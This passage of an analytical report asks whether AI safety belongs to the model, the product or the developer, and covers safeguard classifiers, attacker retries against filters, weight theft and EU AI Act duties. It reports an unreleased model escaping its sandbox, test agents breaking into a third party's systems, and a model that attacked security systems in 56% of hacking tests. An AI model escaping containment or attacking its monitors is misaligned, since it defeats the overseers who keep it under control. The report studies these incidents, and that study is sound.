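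This makes the 7.3-point drop hard to interpret. Gringras found that asking the same questions in open-ended form instead of multiple choice changed safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, partly because the two forms must be scored differently. Some of the drop may therefore come from a garbled question rather than worse behavior by the model. But a real product that splits up tasks can garble a user's request in the same way, and the user then gets a worse answer whatever the cause.

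The effect also varied widely between models, which the average doesn't show. On the same sycophancy questions, the map-reduce harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test. The study has two limitations. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, and the benchmarks are simple compared with the long conversations and agent tasks in which a product's behavior matters most.

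Liu and Han's results on capability show the same pattern of small averages and large exceptions. But at least one of their exceptions had a fairly mechanical cause that an engineer could look for. It is much harder to guess in advance why the same harness would make one model more sycophantic and another less.

### When two models share a product

Fable 5's behavior is a mixture of two models' tendencies, as Anthropic acknowledges. If A is the first model, B the replacement and f(x) the chance that input x leads to a fallback, then

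P_system(y | x) = (1 − f(x)) · P_A(y | x) + f(x) · P_B(y | x)

This has the same form as the formula for a router. f depends on x because a classifier is supposed to send some kinds of requests to B far more often than others. The two models' average scores and the average fallback rate are therefore not enough to calculate the product's behavior.

That calculation can be far off. Suppose 95% of requests are ordinary and 5% are risky, and model A gives harmful answers to risky requests more often than model B does.

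| | Ordinary requests | Risky requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 95% | 5% | 100% |
| Chance of fallback | 1% | 90% | 5.45% |
| Harmful answers, model A | 0.1% | 10% | 0.595% |
| Harmful answers, model B | 0.1% | 4% | 0.295% |
| Harmful answers, whole system | 0.1% | 4.6% | 0.325% |

For risky requests, the system's rate is 10% × 10% + 90% × 4% = 4.6%. Over all requests, it is 95% × 0.1% + 5% × 4.6% = 0.325%, a little over half of model A's rate. Someone who had only the last column and knew that 5.45% of requests go to model B would calculate 94.55% × 0.595% + 5.45% × 0.295%, or about 0.58%, which would make the fallback look almost useless.

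The error has an exact size. If h_A and h_B are the two models' rates of harmful answers to a given request, then

true rate = rate from averages + Cov(f, h_B − h_A)

The covariance is negative here, at about −0.25 points, because fallbacks are most common where B is the safer model. It could be positive if the classifiers fired mostly in sessions with hidden instructions, because Opus 4.8 is easier to hijack with such instructions than Mythos 5. The averages would then make Fable 5 look safer than it is.

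The system's harm rate also depends on its traffic. If risky requests rose from 5% to 20% of the total, the rate would triple to 1%, even with the same two models and classifier. If a developer published f and the harm rates for each kind of request, customers could recalculate the system's rate for their own users. They can't do this with Anthropic's launch figure, that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, because it averages over all kinds of request.

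The formula assumes that the classifier runs before A answers, but some classifiers also take the answer as input. If b(x, y) is the chance of blocking answer y, the first term becomes (1 − b(x, y)) · P_A(y | x), and f(x) is the average of b over A's possible answers. A good classifier of this kind blocks mainly harmful answers, so the product does better than the simple formula predicts.

Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, and that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials. Weighting the two scores by the share of trials without and with a fallback gives 79.1% × 88.0 + 20.9% × 82.7, or about 86.9%, but Fable 5 scored 84.3%. The classifiers may have fired on tasks where Opus 4.8 is especially weak, or changing models in the middle of a task may itself lower the score. A gap of 2.6 points on 89 tasks could also be due to chance.

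Anthropic tested Fable 5 for misuse with its fallback to Opus 4.8 in place. It ran about 440 investigations on each of Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all behind the misuse classifiers in use in early June. In each investigation, a version of Opus 4.8 trained not to refuse tried to get help with something harmful, and could take up to 50 actions. Fable 5 appeared less susceptible to misuse overall than the other two, and it fell back to Opus 4.8 in more than half of the transcripts.

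So this result should be credited to the product, not to the weights. Opus 4.8 did worse than Fable 5 when tested alone, yet it supplied many of Fable 5's answers. The stricter classifiers may have interrupted the attacker at the worst moments, or Mythos 5's weights may have behaved better in the rest of the conversation. Anthropic's scores do not distinguish between these explanations. Because the investigations covered only attempts at misuse, the fallback rate of over half does not indicate how often fallback happens in ordinary use.

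### Filters in tests and in use

Even if a filter has the same error rates in use as in testing, most of the requests it blocks may be harmless, because harmful requests are much rarer in ordinary traffic than in a test. Suppose a filter catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, 99% of its blocks are correct. Among a million real requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, it blocks 990 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so only 9% of its blocks are correct.

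An average catch rate describes a fixed collection of requests, but attackers can send requests unlike those in the collection and try again when they fail. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, a person who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts aren't independent. A filter may block one approach every time, so repeating it doesn't help, or the attacker may learn from each block and improve.

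A determined attacker is in effect searching for the worst case among all the systems that could be built on a model, which the developer could not find when it tested the model. The attacker needs only one system that works. Others may then copy it, and after that the old average describes almost nobody's experience. This is why a filter can have a high catch rate and still miss a successful attack in the same week.

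Measuring how much effort it takes to break the safeguards is more informative. Anthropic wrote that it expected Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, though it did not expect them to be perfect. It also built an automated attacker that could adapt to blocks, which completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Claude Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. Fable 5 held up much better against this attacker, but a more inventive one could succeed more often. Interim findings from outside testers at launch suggested that the safeguards were unusually hard to break but not unbreakable.

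A filter's test results may also fail to carry over from one product to another. Xia, Zhu and colleagues say testers should check, among other qualities, whether a safeguard generalizes, meaning that it stays effective with other models and in other settings. Much of the testing of Fable 5's safeguards used a version fitted to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic was relying on them to generalize.

### What a test of the system has to add

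The guidance from Singapore AISI is mainly for testing one product in one setting. Testers should start by listing what could go wrong there and how bad it would be, including what would happen if a safeguard failed. They should then access the system as its users do, with the same tools, filters and connected services. If the product remembers earlier conversations, the test should include a realistic conversation history. External tools should respond as they would in use, but the whole test should be isolated so that, for example, a trial refund doesn't move real money.

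The test questions have to resemble the work the product will do. For a system that writes medical notes, Singapore AISI recommends tests that ask for summaries of conversations between clinicians and patients instead of answers to multiple-choice questions. The test set should cover harmless and malicious requests, vague and precise ones, and different kinds of users. Experts in the field should check the results, because a general tester may miss errors in a fluent medical note.

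Singapore AISI wants testers to check an agent's steps as well as its outcome, and to compare what the agent did with what it reported. Kapoor and colleagues give a good reason to check the steps. Web benchmarks give a zero both to an agent that gives up and to one that leaks the user's credit card details, and the team found agents booking flights with the wrong card. How strictly to judge the steps depends on the product. An agent with a prescribed procedure should follow it, but one with an open-ended task may reach the right result by an unexpected route.

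Somebody also has to decide what counts as passing. Singapore AISI suggests listing the failures that are unacceptable however rarely they occur, and fixing and retesting the system whenever one does. For everything else, the tester can compare the system with its previous version, with people doing the same job or with similar products. If the system falls short, testing its parts separately can show where. For example, a data leak might come from a tool or from the final answer, and each needs a different fix.

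All this makes the results hard to transfer. Singapore AISI lists comparability as an unsolved problem, since two hospitals that test their own systems properly will use different data, tools and thresholds. It also recommends continuing to monitor a product after release, because users find new uses for it and the services connected to it change. Testers can reuse the pre-release tests as a regression set, a fixed group of cases they rerun to see whether anything has become worse.

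## Is safety a property of the model or of the system?

Testers who follow Singapore AISI's advice learn about one product in one setting. Some researchers believe safety tests can only produce results this specific, because a model on its own is neither safe nor unsafe. Others reply that some dangers are present wherever the model's weights are used. Each side is right about some threats. Other threats depend on how a developer guards and uses all its models, and tests of a single model or product don't cover those.

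### The argument from missing context

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, gave the best-known argument against judging models alone. They argue that the harm an output does usually depends on how somebody uses it, and that the model often has no access to this context, which a person with bad intentions can withhold. Without the context, even a well-trained model can't reliably separate the requests it should refuse from the ones it should answer. They conclude that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without specifying the context.

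Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may mention only an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The malicious part is in the attachment, which the model never receives. A developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails, including ordinary marketing emails.

If a fraudster and a marketer type the same request x, and the model receives nothing else, then

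P(refuse | x, fraudster) = P(refuse | x, marketer)

When a model cannot tell two people apart, Gupta and Tanwisuth's measure of separation, d′, is zero. More training can change how often the model refuses both people, but it still cannot tell them apart.

The same pattern appears in their other examples. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist asks are about synthetic biology in general, so to be certain not to help, a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. A propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

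The biology example now holds up least well. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor could point out that the information was already on the internet and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the pathogen. In June 2026, Anthropic reported an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, so the AI did much more than look things up. But the exercise also supports the argument about context, because the work was defensive and Anthropic still treated the result as evidence about weapons.

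The argument is mainly about misuse, which for Narayanan and Kapoor includes students cheating on homework. They think it applies less strongly to bias, accidents and hidden instructions, and they accept that studying models makes sense when people rely too much on flawed legal or medical advice. They also allow exceptions within misuse, including memorized copyrighted text and sexual images of children. Such images are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so developers should train models to refuse requests for them.

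They originally listed intimate images made without consent as an exception too, until a reader pointed out that the model has no information about whether the person consented. They still think a developer can reasonably block all nude images, because legitimate users would lose far less than if it blocked all emails. The correction makes the exceptions broader than they first appear, because a refusal built into the model works without context if the developer is willing to refuse everyone. How far the exceptions extend therefore depends partly on how much legitimate users would lose.

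Narayanan and Kapoor make four recommendations:

- Defenses against misuse should mainly be outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses work against phishing whoever wrote the message.
- People who judge a release should ask about its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the risk from existing models and other technology.
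- Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to misuse a model, should give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. Asking whether a model can be misused is pointless because the answer is always yes.
- Outsiders should lead the red teaming. A developer that found its model useful for hacking, and had no way to prevent it, would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing such a model, so it would rather not find out.

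OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra does not fit the prediction in the last recommendation. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. But it also had the option to release the model and limit its most advanced hacking abilities to selected testers, which Narayanan and Kapoor's scenario leaves out.

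A product can supply some of the context that the model lacks. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that only verified users should get answers that could be used for good or harm. Anthropic's program for vetted biologists works on this principle. OpenAI's flags for risky Astra users also supply context from outside the model, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. However, the model's learned response to a flag is in its weights.

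### The view from safety engineering

Engineers who study accidents in aircraft, factories and hospitals reached a similar view long before chatbots existed. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, treats safety as a property of the whole system, including the people who operate it and the organizations that set its rules. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI.

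High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) gives an example of each point. Weather models used in aviation are sometimes wrong, but flying stays safe because crews get live measurements and train for sudden changes. A facial recognition system can work perfectly and still do grave harm when someone uses it against particular groups.

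Accidents can also happen when every part works as designed. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. US investigators found that Tesla had not designed the control system to identify a crossing truck, and that the car's design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. The vision system could still have passed a test against its own specification.

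Leveson's method starts with hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to an accident if outside conditions are bad enough. For a chatbot, one hazard might be that a person in crisis relies on it while nothing directs them to human help. The designer turns each hazard into a constraint and decides which part of the system must enforce it. For the chatbot, that part could be the weights, the system prompt or a button in the app.

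The designer then looks for ways the control could go wrong. Dobbe lists unsafe actions, missing actions, actions at the wrong time, and actions that last too long or stop too soon. Fable 5's safeguards flagged almost every hacking test, but often late, so the designer would examine their timing. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts a formal version of this analysis, System Theoretic Process Analysis, to the development and use of AI.

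Safety engineers call safety an emergent property. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) uses the term to mean only that safety is simple to describe for the whole system and needlessly complex or difficult to describe for its parts. A model can therefore still make a system more or less safe. Dobbe also expects engineers to derive the model's requirements from the needs of the whole system.

One problem with this view is that it also counts against assessing a product. Dobbe writes that "AI models cannot be safe in isolation", and criticizes the International AI Safety Report for defining "system" to include interfaces and filters but not users and organizations. By that standard, claude.ai with its prompt, classifiers and fallback is still only a component. Like the bare model, it lacks the information to determine whether an essay is somebody's homework. Dobbe accepts this consequence, calling "safe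 general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggesting simpler, more specialized tools for many safety-critical jobs. This may be good advice for a hospital, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether to release a general-purpose model to millions of people.

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains why the usual methods are hard to apply here. An engineer first draws a boundary around the system. If the boundary is too small, the engineer misses risks they are responsible for, and if it is too large, they have to deal with risks they can't control. The engineer then usually argues that the system is safe for its intended use under stated conditions. But a general-purpose chatbot has few stated conditions, and deliberate misuse is one of the main worries.

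Car manufacturing offers a partial solution. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) contrasts "upstream" work on general models with "downstream" work on products in context. The same humanoid robot, for example, poses different risks in a factory and in a care home. The paper considers the "safety element out of context", a part that a supplier develops before knowing which car will contain it. The supplier states its assumptions about how the part will be used, and the carmaker checks that they hold. An AI developer could similarly state that its results assume, for example, that a certain classifier is in place or that the model has no access to payments.

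### Dangers that stay with the weights

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the context of use, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor did not go quite that far, since they denied that aligning models is useless. The two essays also answer somewhat different questions, because Narayanan and Kapoor ask where someone can establish that an AI is safe, while Cullen asks where someone can make it safer. For example, a developer that removes dangerous virology papers from the training data may make every product built on the model a little safer without being able to certify that any of them is safe.

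The location of a safeguard matters most when the weights leave the developer's control. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) classes training-data filtering and post-training as model-level measures, and monitoring and access control as deployment-level measures. Model-level measures are part of the weights and go with every copy, while deployment-level measures stay on the developer's servers.

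The case for judging the model is strong when its weights are published, because anyone who downloads them can run them with any system prompt and no classifier, or train them further to remove refusals. The developer cannot recall the copies. A safety claim of the form P(y in H | x, w, c) ≤ ε would have to cover every configuration anyone might build and every altered version of the weights. Tests of the developer's own app reveal little about that range, so it is more useful to know what the weights can do when a skilled person tries to get dangerous help from them.

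Narayanan and Kapoor conclude almost the opposite. They argue that if the important defenses are outside the model, publishing its weights may make little difference to safety. They had worked on a comparison that found a low marginal risk from open models in automatically detecting software flaws, and a substantial one in creating intimate images without consent. The result on software flaws concerned the models of early 2024, so it would be a poor guide to publishing the weights of a model like Astra, which built a chain of attacks that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. Narayanan and Kapoor also recognize a possible advantage of closed models. The provider can review hundreds of requests from one account, which reveals much more about intent than a single request, but nobody can do this when the model runs on the attacker's own computer.

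Stealing a model's weights has the same result as publishing them, except that fewer people get them. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic wrote that a highly sophisticated and well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not think that such states were prioritizing these attempts, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market. It rated the catastrophic risk from new biological or chemical weapons as low, but higher than for any of its previous models and with significant uncertainty.

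The risk from theft has two factors:

risk = P(theft | the developer's security) × harm(w, the thief's configuration)

If someone steals a model's weights, the harm depends on the weights and on what the thief can build around them. The chance of theft depends on locks, networks and staff, which no test of the model can measure. So even for the risk of theft, assessing the model is necessary but not enough.

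Some of a model's harmful tendencies also appear in every product built on it. Each company that builds on Fable 5 through the API has to correct the model's responses about self-harm separately, whereas a fix in training would reach all of them when they adopted the new weights.

### The developer as a third unit

A model can do damage before it is part of any product. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI says the two-week pause followed an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents taking a hacking test broke into a third party's systems. If only finished products were assessed, the assessment would have come too late.

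OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 already addressed part of this problem by requiring safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability, whatever the company's release plans. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical. The company is rewriting its safety rules after the incident, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

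A model in development still runs inside a system, though not one that customers use. The developer gives the model tools, permissions and perhaps a network connection, and decides who monitors it. Assessing this system means looking at the company as well as the model.

OpenAI proposes safety cases for individual training runs. Traditional safety cases concern deployment in a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. The paper's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices, and how to investigate incidents in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

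Training changes the weights throughout the run, so the safety case has to show that the surrounding controls will hold for weights that don't exist yet, which tests of one snapshot can't do alone. OpenAI doesn't claim to have achieved this. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged the company's protections by stage, with an emphasis on containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against both misuse and misaligned behavior after release.

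Anthropic has gone further towards judging the developer as a whole. Its Risk Reports, which began in February 2026, discuss the overall risk "given our full suite of models and risk mitigations", while a system card discusses one new model and how it changes the latest risk assessment. Anthropic plans to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, not necessarily with each new model. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the reports cover all publicly deployed models and those internal models that Anthropic thinks could pose significant risks beyond those of its public ones.

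Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff heavily used Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and agent work. Anthropic does not intend to release Model 2, so a reader who relied on the cards for major releases might never learn about it. In the same August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

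Assessing the whole developer also covers mistakes by its staff. In a risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think the errors posed significant safety risks at that level of capability, but said the same standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable models. Tests of the model's answers might not have revealed such errors.

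Anthropic also limits the Risk Reports to a small number of catastrophic risks. The rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that offensive hacking has no chapter or formal rating of its own in the August report, although it is the largest cause of changes throughout the document. The August report describes the situation on July 15, before the release of Claude Opus 5, so even a company-wide assessment is soon missing a model. Anthropic is assessing itself in these reports, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides for external review, which is especially valuable for security evidence that the company can't safely publish.

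### Four threats compared

The table shows what someone could learn about four threats by assessing the model, the product or the developer.

| Threat | Model | Product | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse through an app | The most help that the weights could give | Whether filters and access checks withhold that help | Whether another of its models offers an easier route |
| Theft of weights | What a thief could do with them | Almost nothing | How hard the theft would be |
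| Misaligned action inside the developer | How often the model exceeds its authority in tests | Little, if staff use a different configuration | Whether sandboxes and monitoring would contain it |
| Harm to a vulnerable user | Tendencies that new products start with | How the chatbot responds to such a person | Whether the company notices and corrects failures |

Narayanan and Kapoor's view works best for misuse through an app. The same weights pose different risks behind different filters and access checks, so the product is the smallest adequate unit of assessment. But attackers can also choose among products. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, all involving Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos and credits their safeguards with greatly reducing the harmful hacking tasks these models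 can perform. The comparison is uneven, because Fable 5 appeared only in June and was suspended for part of the period, and Anthropic can count only the cases it detects. Still, a strong safety result for Fable 5 doesn't show that Anthropic's customers can do little harm, since they can also use its other models.

The risk from stolen model weights depends on the model and the developer's security. When Anthropic replaced one Fable 5 safeguard in June and retrained another in August, it didn't change what a thief would get. A thief who took the weights behind Fable 5 would also have those behind Mythos 5, so the separate names make no difference to this risk. Someone who assessed only the product could correctly report that safety had improved even though the risk from theft had not changed.

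On the system view, developers can prevent misaligned action by restricting what a model is able to do. *AI Safety Is a Category Error* describes a hypothetical model whose only possible outputs are "HotDog" and "Not HotDog", so it can do nothing else however intelligent it is. This approach works well for narrow tasks such as detecting hot dogs. But developers give their most capable models code, tools and network access because the work requires them, and a model that is good at hacking may get past the limits around it.

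OpenAI tested this tendency after the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment, with security systems that they could attack instead of solving the task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests, and that Astra did so in none. The harness and instructions were meant to resemble the benchmark, so the difference is good evidence about the two models in that situation, but weaker evidence about ordinary office work.

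OpenAI also believes that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the original incident. If so, the product was better protected than the company's test environment, and a favorable assessment of the product would have missed the risk in that environment. For this threat, an assessor needs to know both the model's tendencies and the developer's controls on internal use. Cullen's advice to choose the level case by case fits this well, but the assessor would still have to work out that both levels are needed.

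For harm to a vulnerable user, the product is again the smallest adequate unit. The claude.ai prompt made a large difference in conversations about self-harm, so a result for the bare model does not describe what users of that app experience. A Risk Report limited to catastrophes would not cover the harm at all. Dobbe's wider boundary also includes problems that a product test can miss. Testers with simulated users can check that a chatbot offers a helpline number, but someone also has to check that a person answers it. The eating disorder helpline in Claude's training is an example. The advice was presumably sound when written but became wrong when the helpline closed, a change outside both the model and the product.

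## Which unit do laws and regulators use?

European lawmakers regulate both models and systems, with separate duties for each. California and New York attach their main duties for frontier AI to the model. In June 2026, the US government restricted two Anthropic products by name, although both run on the same weights. None of these rules uses the exact configuration as its unit. A rewritten system prompt or a loosened filter therefore matters in law only if its effects are serious enough, and the texts rarely define that threshold.

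### Two sets of duties in the EU

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, regulates AI systems according to their uses and general-purpose AI models according to their capabilities. *Article 3*, which the European Commission reproduces online, defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. It defines a general-purpose AI model as an AI model that "displays significant generality", competently performs a wide range of tasks and can be built into many different systems.

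Article 3 of the EU AI Act contains 68 definitions, but none of "AI model" on its own. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, partly fills the gap by describing a model as a component that becomes a system when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The European Commission expects AI agents to count as systems on this basis, because they usually have some form of interface. By the same reasoning, claude.ai and ChatGPT are systems, and each runs on one or more general-purpose AI models. The recital doesn't settle whether a safeguard classifier is part of the model or the system if the developer runs it on every request, including API requests.

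Companies that provide general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give information to those who build on the models. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply to the model, but they extend to risks from its use, and a developer may well meet them with filters outside the weights.

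The heaviest duties on systems apply to high-risk uses, such as hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements, including those for accuracy, robustness and human oversight. A general chatbot isn't normally high-risk, because its provider doesn't intend it for any of these uses. The provider mostly has transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI.

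Only one of the two sets of rules is fully in force. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows that the model duties began to apply in August 2025 and that enforcement started on August 2, 2026. The high-risk rules were due to apply on that second date for the uses the Act lists, and a year later for AI in certain products that already have EU safety rules. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published on July 24, postponed these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The delay is partly due to missing technical standards, only one of which had appeared by October. So in December 2026, Anthropic has enforceable duties for the model behind Fable 5, but the rule on modified systems doesn't yet apply to a company selling a hiring tool built on Fable 5.

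One regulator can often examine both the model and the system. Under Article 75, the Commission's AI Office supervises many of the systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the office among the main changes in the Omnibus. When the Commission evaluates a model, EU rules issued in 2026 let it demand access "to inspect and modify the system state" during an interaction. This can include every level of access that the provider's employees have, without technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. An evaluator could presumably ask to test the weights behind Fable 5 first without the classifiers and then with them on.

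The Commission's first inquiries cover developers' own conduct as well as their models and products. According to a report summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessment and security.

### When a change makes a new system

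The AI Act has a test for deciding when a high-risk system needs a new assessment. A "substantial modification" is a change made after the system reaches the market that satisfies the condition

unplanned and (affects compliance or changes the intended purpose)

A change is "unplanned" if the provider did not foresee it in the initial conformity assessment. "Compliance" refers to the high-risk requirements. After a substantial modification, the law treats the result as a new system and requires a new conformity assessment. A customer who makes such a modification takes on the provider's duties.

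The word "affected" in the definition doesn't specify better or worse, so on a literal reading even an improvement might count. The EU's general guide to product rules, the Blue Guide, has a more helpful rule of thumb. Under that rule, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a change counts if it takes the product outside the original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and requires new protective measures. The provider doesn't have to repeat tests of anything the change doesn't affect.

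Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release, or to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Medical-device regulators accept similar change plans. A chatbot with frozen weights doesn't learn in this sense, but its provider can still rely on the main definition of substantial modification, which covers only changes that were "not foreseen or planned".

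A conformity assessment can therefore cover a range of configurations, like the range C in the safety claim P(y in H | x, w, c) ≤ ε. Schnurr calls the breadth of the initial assessment a strategic choice for the provider. A narrow assessment is cheaper at first, but more later changes will count as unplanned. A very broad one would spare the provider many reassessments, as long as its evidence supports the whole range.

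In Schnurr's example, a retailer buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The human resources department later uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it their attendance records and adds a feature that analyzes video. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to classify. The department might lower the cut-off for the shortlist in the vendor's settings menu, or retrain the system on the latest year of applications. The vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version. Lowering the cut-off could alter who gets an interview even though nobody has changed the code or the training data.

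The test can also miss a change because the legal unit is too small. In another example, a hospital uses one vendor's system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery, and another vendor's alarm system uses that estimate to set how quickly it raises an alert on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system under an approved plan, which improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The unchanged alarm system now receives scores unlike those in its validation tests and may give worse warnings. The combination has become more dangerous, even though neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

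The Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 treat linked and agentic systems as high-risk when their coordinated actions serve a high-risk purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. This helps to decide which combinations the strict rules cover, but not which later changes to a combination require a new assessment. The AI Office is preparing guidance on substantial modification, but DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, which lists the Commission's guidelines up to July 2026, includes none on that subject.

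General-purpose chatbots have a different problem. Their providers never carried out a conformity assessment, so there is no baseline for judging a changed version. A change of purpose can still bring them under the high-risk rules. A company that uses a chatbot's API to build a program that filters job applications becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if the chatbot stays the same. It is much less clear what happens if recruiters start asking an ordinary office assistant to compare candidates.

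### When a change makes a new model

For models, the amount of training matters more than the effect on behavior. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that guidelines from July 2025 set out how the Commission interprets the key terms. Under these guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run and includes anything the same provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release. These later changes don't create a new model.

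A model in EU law is therefore a larger unit than a snapshot. When OpenAI put newly trained weights into ChatGPT under the name GPT-4o in April 2025, the old and new weights would have counted as the same model under this reading, assuming that OpenAI had not started again from a new pre-training run. Developers then don't face a fresh set of obligations after every round of training, but "the same model" can behave noticeably differently from one week to the next.

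Different rules apply if another company changes the model. That company becomes a provider in its own right if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of this, the guidelines compare the computing power used:

C_modification > ⅓ · C_original

If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold for the modification is 10²⁵. If a company can't find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

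Computing power is easy to count and gives companies a predictable answer, but it can be a poor guide to risk. Training a published model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes only a tiny fraction of the original computation. By this measure the result is still the old model, even though it has lost one of its main safeguards. The measure is only indicative, so the Commission could take a different view of such a case. Under the current wording, though, the person who removed the refusals has little reason to expect a provider's duties.

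### What the Code of Practice adds

The European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives model providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Its transparency chapter commits signatories to keeping their model documentation up to date. Its safety and security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, comes closer than the Act to using the system as the unit.

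That chapter formally concerns models. But signatories agree to consider the software around a model when they assess its risks, because that software can change how well the safeguards work. They also send the AI Office a Model Report, which contains the system prompt and describes the versions of the model they offer, including any differences in safeguards. Under this wording, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 look like two versions of one model.

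Signatories must update the report when they have reason to believe that their argument for the model's safety no longer holds in some material respect. The code's examples include further training, access to additional tools, more computing power when the model answers, and material changes in how the model is used or built into systems. If a signatory makes the change deliberately, it generally has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

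Loosening a filter can therefore require a new risk assessment without creating a new model. The developer is still the first to decide whether the effect is material, and it can misjudge this, as Anthropic did with the word limit in Claude Code.

### Version information in the technical documents

The EU AI Act requires more detailed version information for high-risk systems than for models. Annex IV lists what the documentation of a high-risk system must contain, and Annex XI does the same for general-purpose models. Annex XII covers what the provider of a model must tell companies that build on it.

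| Information | High-risk system (Annex IV) | Model, for regulators (Annex XI) | Model, for companies building on it (Annex XII) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own version | Yes, and how it relates to earlier ones | Not listed | Not listed |
| Release date | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Versions of related software | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
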